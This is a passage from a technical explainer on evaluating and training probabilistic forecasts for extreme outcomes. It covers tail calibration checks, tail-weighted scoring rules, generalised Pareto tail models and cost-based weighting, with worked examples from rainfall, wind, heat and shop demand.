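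The original ensemble was too narrow and biased upwards, and its tail errors grew as the threshold rose. Smoothing improved the tail but appeared to worsen overall calibration. Both corrected versions, one logistic and one extreme value, were much better calibrated overall. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1 percent better, so a weather service relying on the usual checks would choose it. But the tail checks showed that its tail was much too light and that the extreme value version was far more reliable for heavy rain.

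The extreme value version did not pass every test. The table gives its p-values, where low values are evidence against calibration.

| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The other three forecasts had p-values of essentially zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm. Allen and colleagues call the extreme value forecasts tail calibrated on the basis of their plots, but the tests support only the weaker conclusion that these forecasts are the best of the four. The tests also assume independent cases. One storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so the p-values overstate the evidence against all four forecasts.

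In 2025, Allen and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for recalibrating the tail, largely because forecasters had no tools to evaluate the results. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) addresses tail recalibration.

### Record heat

A normal distribution's tail can be too heavy for heat, even though the logistic tail was too light for rain. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared probabilistic forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 from the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, an EMOS correction of it that uses a normal distribution, and two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The table gives occurrence ratios for forecasts three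 days ahead.

| Forecast | Above the 90th percentile | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| EMOS correction | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| WeatherNext2 | close to 1 | 0.97 |

Records were 48 percent more frequent than the physics-based ensemble implied. The EMOS correction overshot, predicting about 39 percent more records than occurred. Both AI ensembles also passed the severity check closely.

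EMOS forecast too many records, a fault that checking only the records that occurred would have hidden. Between 9 and 16 percent of those records lay above all the EMOS ensemble members, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext2 and 39 to 45 percent for the physics-based ensemble. EMOS looks as good as the best AI model on this measure because the measure doesn't penalize forecasting too many records. On a proper score for whether a record would occur, EMOS improved on the physics-based ensemble by 14 percent, compared with 24 percent for WeatherNext2 and 21 percent for WeatherGen.

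This is strong evidence that the AI ensembles forecast heat well in 2022. But a single year contains a limited number of heatwaves, and Wessel and colleagues warn that individual events strongly affect the results at particular places.

### When only quantiles are available

The full check needs F(y) for every outcome above the threshold, which the shop's nine quantiles don't provide. The manager can do a coarser check by using each day's 0.975 quantile as that day's threshold. In the 400-day record, demand exceeded that quantile on 16 days, and the forecaster expected 10, so the occurrence ratio is 1.6. Demand exceeded the 0.995 quantile on 4 of those 16 days, or 25 percent. The forecast share is 0.005 / 0.025 = 20 percent, so there is no sign of wrong severity in the record. But with only 16 days, the true share could be from about 7 to 52 percent.

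This check is a coverage test and has the same weaknesses. The threshold moves with the forecast, so biases can cancel, and two forecasters are judged against different thresholds. A fixed threshold avoids this, but the quantiles may then give only a range for the probability of exceeding it, as they did for the van that holds 140 units. If the forecaster stated the same nine quantiles on all 400 days, those quantiles would be consistent with demand above 140 on anywhere from 10 to 66 days.

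A set of quantile forecasts does not specify how far demand may go beyond the outermost quantile. The manager can check this only if the forecaster also provides another forecast, such as the average demand on days above that quantile, or if the two agree on a tail shape. If they rely on an agreed shape, a failed check may mean that the shape was wrong rather than the quantiles.

### Choosing the threshold and pooling cases

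A high threshold isolates the extreme tail but leaves few outcomes to examine. The table shows the trade-off for 400 independent days. The last column is the standard error of the occurrence ratio for a calibrated forecaster.

| Threshold | Expected days above it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.835 quantile | 66 | 0.11 |
| 0.975 quantile | 10 | 0.31 |
| 0.995 quantile | 2 | 0.71 |

The 0.835 quantile gives the most precise ratio, but it mostly measures ordinary busy days. If the forecasts are good there but bad further out, the ratio will be precise but misleading. Repeating the check at several thresholds and looking for a trend, such as the physics-based ensemble's rise from 1.14 to 1.48, is safer. A trend is still hard to interpret when the number of cases falls at the same time. For example, the extreme value forecasts of rain failed the severity test at 5 and 10 mm but passed it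 at 15 mm. Their tail may be better further out, or 400 outcomes may be too few to reveal an error that 2,400 could.

Pooling shops or weather stations provides a larger number of extreme outcomes to check, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can with ordinary coverage. If all shops shared one threshold, the large shops would dominate the check, because 171 units may be an extraordinary day for one shop and a normal day for another. Setting each shop's threshold from its own past sales makes the cases more comparable.

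When Allen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each rain station, forecasts of how often heavy rain would occur looked more reliable. All three methods they examined with these thresholds still failed the severity check.

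## Balancing central accuracy against tail reliability

A forecaster who stated the true distribution would not have to trade accuracy in the centre against accuracy in the tail. The true quantile minimises expected pinball loss at every level, so the nine true quantiles also minimise the expected total for any positive weights on the levels. Estimating each quantile separately also avoids the trade-off. For example, moving the shop's 0.995 quantile from 236 to 250 units changes neither the median nor its loss.

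In practice, estimates at different quantile levels usually depend on one another. Many models use one distribution shape for both the centre and the tail. Tail data are often too scarce to estimate an extreme quantile without also using data from the centre. Training also usually minimises a single total loss, to which the tail contributes little.

### A wrong shape

Suppose outcomes follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and a forecaster fits a normal distribution with the correct median. She can choose only the standard deviation, so she can match one interval but not all four. The table gives the actual coverage for four choices.

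| How she chooses the standard deviation | Value | 50% interval | 67% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the quartiles | 1.13 | 50% | 65% | 89% | 93.9% |
| Lowest total pinball loss at nine levels | 1.39 | 58% | 73% | 93% | 96.3% |
| The same, with tenfold weight on the 99% ends | 1.74 | 68% | 81% | 96% | 97.9% |
| Match the ends of the 99% interval | 2.27 | 78% | 89% | 98% | 99.0% |

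If the forecaster matches the quartiles, the 99% interval misses six times as often as stated. Matching the ends of the 99% interval instead makes the 50% interval twice as wide as it should be. Minimising the total loss gives a compromise in which all four intervals have the wrong coverage. Putting more weight on the outermost quantiles improves the 99% interval but worsens the 50% interval.

These figures assume unlimited data, so a longer record wouldn't help. A distribution family with an adjustable tail would help, but the forecaster would then also have to estimate the tail weight.

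### Few observations in the tail

A forecaster can avoid assuming a shape by reading the quantile directly from past data. With n independent observations, the variance of that estimate is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n × f(q)²),

where f(q) is the probability density at the true quantile q. The density is low in the tail, so neighbouring observations are far apart and the estimate can move a long way if a few of them change. The table gives the standard error at each level as a multiple of the median's.

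| Level | Normal | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.835 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.975 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.995 | 3.9 | 21.6 |

Heavy tails make an extreme quantile both more important and harder to estimate. With 400 observations from the t distribution, the standard error at level 0.995 is about 25 percent of the quantile. This figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a large-sample formula and only two observations should lie beyond the quantile. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (Pasche and Engelke, 2022) shows that in samples of 1,000, estimates of quantiles above level 0.999 are clearly too low, because they can't exceed the largest observation.

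Assuming a shape for the distribution reduces this noise. If the data are normal, estimating the 0.995 quantile from the sample mean and standard deviation is as precise as reading it directly from 5.5 times as many observations. But if the data follow the t distribution, the normal estimate converges to 4.46, which is 24 percent below the true quantile of 5.84. With 400 observations, this bias is about as large as the direct estimate's standard error, so neither method is clearly better. With 4,000, the standard error falls to 8 percent but the bias remains, so the direct estimate is more accurate.

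A third option is to estimate the degrees of freedom too. *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate* (2026) weighs the risk of assuming normal errors against the extra noise that the larger model adds.

Noise in the tail also makes forecasts change more from one update to the next. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) adds a training penalty for such changes and notes that tail forecasts are naturally less stable than central ones. A penalty that treats all quantiles alike therefore acts mostly on the tails, but the forecaster can also target the centre or the tails specifically.

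### How little the tail counts in the total

For a standard normal distribution, the expected pinball loss at the true quantile equals the density at that quantile. The shop's nine levels therefore contribute the following shares of the total expected loss.

| Quantiles | Expected loss, both ends together | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.399 | 23.8% |
| Ends of the 50% interval | 0.636 | 37.9% |
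| Ends of the 67% interval | 0.496 | 29.6% |
| Ends of the 95% interval | 0.117 | 7.0% |
| Ends of the 99% interval | 0.029 | 1.7% |

Suppose a forecaster reuses the ends of her 95% interval as the ends of her 99% interval. The 99% interval then misses five times as often as it should, but the total loss rises by only 0.6 percent. Shifting all nine quantiles by 0.11 standard deviations raises it by the same amount, so a user who compares total losses can't tell a serious fault in the tail from a trivial one in the centre. Heavy tails change this only slightly, since the ends of the 99% interval contribute 3.5 percent of the total loss for the t distribution.

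The same imbalance affects training. A fitting algorithm will lower the loss at the quartiles by 1 percent even if that raises the loss at the ends of the 99% interval by 20 percent. The forecaster can counter this by giving the outer levels more weight. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) derives weights intended to balance the levels' contributions to the loss. Under a normal distribution, the 0.995 quantile would need about 28 times the median's weight to contribute equally.

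Training can deliberately give the central estimate the largest weight. *Beyond MSE* (2026) does this for a short-range rain forecast trained on a central estimate and two upper quantiles. It includes the upper quantiles partly to help the network learn features that also improve the central forecast.

### Weighting by outcome

Giving extra weight to the days that turned out to be extreme changes which forecast has the lowest expected loss, although the idea is more intuitive. Judging forecasters only on such days has the same flaw.

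Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, tested the idea on two-day-ahead forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They corrected the weather model's ensemble with EMOS and, in training, multiplied each day's CRPS by a weight that rose with the observed wind, up to the 90th percentile. On days with extreme wind, the weighted model's CRPS was 26 percent better than that of a model trained without the weights. But it predicted extremes far too often, and over all days its Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probability that an extreme would occur, was 18 percent worse.

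*Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) uses a similar weight when training a network to add local detail to coarse rainfall maps. For the upper quantiles, it multiplies the pinball loss by six whenever rainfall exceeds a threshold set at the 75th percentile. If the true chance of exceeding that threshold is 25 percent, the weighted loss at level 0.95 is lowest on average at the true 0.981 quantile, so a network that minimised it perfectly would overstate the 0.95 quantile. This may offset a tendency to predict too little heavy rain, but the stated level is no longer accurate.

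Weights that depend on what the forecaster already knows avoid this problem. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) gives more weight to forecasts made when the current value of the series is extreme, whatever happens next. This weighting doesn't change the best forecast for any starting point, but it directs more of the model's capacity to the extreme ones.

Giving extreme events extra weight in training can improve forecasts, but too much weight can do harm. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports that giving strong radar echoes more weight when training HRRRCast, a machine-learning weather model, improved forecasts of intense rain. Very strong weighting made the forecast distribution less realistic, so the developers capped the weight.

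### Training with tail-weighted scores

The threshold-weighted CRPS, by contrast, is proper, so Wessel and colleagues also trained their wind models to minimize it, with thresholds at each station's 80th or 90th percentile. In tests on the following 15 months, the tail score improved by about 0.8 percent on average with the lower threshold and 1.3 percent with the higher one.

With the higher threshold, the ordinary CRPS became 3.6 percent worse for a truncated normal distribution and 2.9 percent worse for a truncated logistic one. Larger gains in the tail generally came with larger losses overall. The percentage gains and losses are on different scales, so a user can't subtract one from the other.

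Two compromises reduced the cost:

- Training on the CRPS plus 20 times its threshold-weighted version kept nearly all of the tail gain for the truncated normal, and cut the overall loss from 3.6 to 1.6 percent.
- Averaging the distribution functions of the two trained models, with 60 percent of the weight on the ordinary one, kept most of the tail gain and avoided most of the overall loss.

The second method is more convenient if users' needs change, because the forecaster can adjust the weights without retraining either model.

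In a simulation by Wessel and colleagues, the training score affected which parameter was estimated well. They drew 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one, then tried to recover the normal part's location and the tail's shape together. Training with the CRPS identified the location well but not the tail shape, while training with the threshold-weighted CRPS did the reverse.

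In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) compared linear EMOS models with neural networks on Dutch winter winds. A linear model trained only on the range above 12 metres per second, about the 95th percentile, improved the Brier score for the strongest winds by up to about 20 percent, but was as much as 50 percent worse for moderate winds. A more flexible model may avoid much of this trade-off.

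The best neural networks improved above 12 metres per second with no noticeable loss below that speed. They used a mild weighting, with about 1.6 times as much weight at 20 metres per second as at zero. One of the best weightings for the linear models had a ratio of about 50, and using it on the networks made them substantially worse at most wind speeds. Hakvoort and colleagues suggest that the networks need information from ordinary winds to correct their forecasts of extreme ones.

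This fits the explanation that the conflict comes from a model too rigid to describe both ranges. But it is one result from a seven-month test period, and the estimates above 15 metres per second are very uncertain. The linear model trained on the tail also remained the best above 17 metres per second. Replacing the linear model with a network improved the Brier score by 10 to 15 percent, while reweighting the network improved it by about 5 percent, so improving the model may help more than adjusting the weighting.

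Training a model on a score does not guarantee the best result on that score. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on a range of proper scores. The version trained on a given score was often not the best by that score. They recommend choosing the evaluation score to suit the decision and treating the training score as a setting to test.

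### Penalising tail miscalibration

A tail-weighted score rewards information as well as calibration, so a model can score well and still produce unreliable tail probabilities. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* adds a direct penalty for tail miscalibration to the average CRPS during training. The penalty is a multiple of the distance between the diagonal and the result of the occurrence and severity checks for tail calibration.

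The penalty must include both checks. One based on severity alone made the excesses look better calibrated but severely damaged every other measure.

The main test used the same 124 British stations and test months as the earlier wind study, but with forecasts three days ahead. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile. The table compares adding the penalty with adding a threshold-weighted CRPS, each multiplied by five, for three kinds of model. The distributional network is a neural network that outputs the parameters of a truncated normal distribution, and the generative network produces samples without assuming a distribution. All changes are relative to training on the CRPS alone.

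| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration error | Tail calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | 4.77% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |
| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | 0.09% worse | 14% worse | 45% better |
| Distributional network | Tail penalty | 0.12% worse | 16% worse | 2% better |
| Distributional network | Weighted CRPS | 0.11% worse | 10% better | 49% better |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 0.98% worse | 42% worse | 57% better |
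| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | 0.15% worse | 1% better | 49% better |

EMOS was well calibrated overall to begin with, so the 187 percent deterioration is relative to a small initial error. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than its overall calibration deteriorated. Even so, the weighted CRPS looks like the better first choice. It achieved most of the tail improvement with a small fraction of the loss in overall calibration, and it did far better than the penalty for the distributional network. That network's tail was already reasonably good in some training runs, and in those runs the penalty mostly added noise.

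None of the three kinds of model was calibrated in the tail after ordinary training, so flexibility alone wasn't enough. The study also trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. CRPS and overall calibration were almost the same across the 100 versions, but tail calibration varied widely. A forecaster who trains one network and checks only its CRPS therefore can't tell whether its tail is well calibrated. Both added terms greatly reduced the variation in tail calibration.

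Choosing the version with the best tail forecasts on separate data would barely worsen CRPS. But with few extreme days in those data, that version might have done best by chance.

### A separate model for the tail

Instead of adjusting one model to suit both ranges, a forecaster can use a second model above a threshold. She estimates a moderately high quantile u, at level τ₀, by ordinary quantile regression. She then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which past outcomes exceeded that quantile. A more extreme quantile, at level τ, is

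u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1],

where σ is the scale and ξ the shape of the fitted tail.

With the threshold u at the shop's 0.835 quantile, the tail estimate uses all of the about 66 days above u in a 400-day record, not just the two above the 0.995 quantile. If u is 118 units and the fit gives σ = 23 and ξ = 0.2, the estimated 0.995 quantile is 118 + 115 × (33^0.2 − 1) = 234 units.

The estimate is still uncertain, because with 66 excesses the standard error of ξ is about 0.15. If σ stays at 23, the 0.995 quantile is 206 with ξ = 0.05 and 276 with ξ = 0.35. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other. A lower threshold would supply more data, but Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that this reduces variance but increases bias, because the Pareto approximation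 is worse closer to the centre.

The tail model can also use current information. Pasche and Engelke used a neural network to predict σ and ξ from recent observations and the moderately high quantile. They tested it on simulated series of 7,000 values, where about 1,400 lie above the 0.8 quantile and only three or four above the 0.9995 quantile. Their method was the most accurate at extreme levels. A version that used the predictors for the threshold but not for the tail did poorly.

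They also applied the method to the river Aare in Bern, fitting it to data from 1930 to 1958. On 21 August 2005, the day before a serious flood passed the estimated 100-year level, the modelled chance of passing that level the next day was 920 times the usual probability. A 100-year level has a daily probability of about 1 in 36,500, so the forecast was roughly 2.5 percent. An ordinary central forecast could easily have given no such warning, although a single flood can't show whether probabilities of 2.5 percent are calibrated.

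A Pareto tail can also extend conformal prediction to levels too extreme for the number of calibration cases. Engelke and colleagues describe a version that fits the tail to the calibration scores. Its guarantee is weaker than that of standard conformal prediction because it holds only in large samples and under assumptions about the tail.

A single neural network can also separate the quantile levels. *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* gives them separate output layers. The median rainfall is close to zero at most points on the map, while the 0.999 quantile has to respond to rare extremes, so the two need different spatial patterns. The separation is only partial because the levels still share the earlier layers.

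### Pooling series and mixing methods

Pooling similar series provides more tail data without lowering the threshold. Wessel and colleagues varied the number of stations used to train each wind model. Training on the tail-weighted score helped little for single stations and gave reliable gains only when enough stations shared one model. Those gains required more stations at the 90th percentile threshold than at the 80th, and more with one year of data than with 21 months.

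The shop's chain could let each store keep its own median, threshold and scale, and estimate only the tail's shape from all stores together. With 40 stores, the number of excesses would rise from 66 to 2,640, and the standard error of the shape would fall from 0.15 to about 0.02 if the excesses were independent. The real gain would be smaller because a heatwave can affect every store at once. Pooling also biases the shape estimate for individual stores if their tails differ. A store beside a stadium may have a much heavier tail than the rest, and the shared shape would leave it short of stock on match days. Grouping similar stores first limits this bias, as Wessel and colleagues did with stations that had similar winds.

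A forecaster can even use unrelated methods for different levels, since a model that does well in the interior may do badly in the tails, as TiRex did in the comparison with t0-alpha. In *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues (2021) concluded from the M5 data that the best method depends on the quantile and the type of series. They also found that relatively simple methods based on past data led to better inventory performance than more sophisticated ones. A retailer could therefore use a complex model for the median and past errors for the upper quantiles.

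The central and tail forecasts have to be consistent with each other. If one method puts the 0.835 quantile at 118 units and another puts the 0.975 quantile at 112, the quantiles cross. The Pareto method prevents this by adding a positive amount to the threshold. But if the central model sets the threshold 10 units too low, every tail quantile will also be 10 units too low.

### Letting costs set the balance

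For stocking decisions, the natural weight on each product's pinball loss is the sum of its per-unit shortage and surplus costs. Suppose the shop loses 3 euros for each sandwich it is short and 1 euro for each one left over, while for a medicine it loses 199 euros per unit short and 1 euro per unit left over. The weights are then 4 for the sandwiches at level 0.75 and 200 for the medicine at level 0.995.

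If demand for each product is normal with a standard deviation of 30 units, uncertainty costs the shop about 38 euros a day for sandwiches and 87 euros for the medicine, even with perfect forecasts. The tail accounts for most of this cost, but an unweighted score would give level 0.995 less than 5 percent of the weight of level 0.75.

Now compare the two faulty forecasts from earlier, which had the same total pinball loss.

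| Fault | Increase in total pinball loss | Extra daily cost, sandwiches | Extra daily cost, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% ends placed at the 95% ends | 0.6% | €0 | €28.70 |
| All quantiles shifted by 0.11 standard deviations | 0.6% | €0.20 | €0.50 |

The first fault costs this shop about 40 times as much as the second. It would cost nothing at a shop that sells only sandwiches, so the second fault would be worse there.

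Costs are often less clear than this. A hospital may not be able to put a price on a missing bed, and a bank's losses may stop being proportional once they threaten its survival. It is then easier to set a minimum standard, such as a miss rate no higher than 1 percent in each tail, and choose the forecast with the best overall score among those that meet it. Another option is to compare the available compromises first. Hakvoort and colleagues searched for models that no other model beat on both the ordinary and the tail-weighted CRPS, then picked from that group. A public agency whose users have different costs can report the two scores separately, because any single total would favour some users over others.

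The tail is just as hard to estimate when errors there are costly. If the shop trained a model on its own 400 days with a weight of 200 at level 0.995, the result would depend heavily on the two or three busiest days. The more the tail matters, the stronger the case for pooling data across stores or fitting a separate tail model before increasing the weight.
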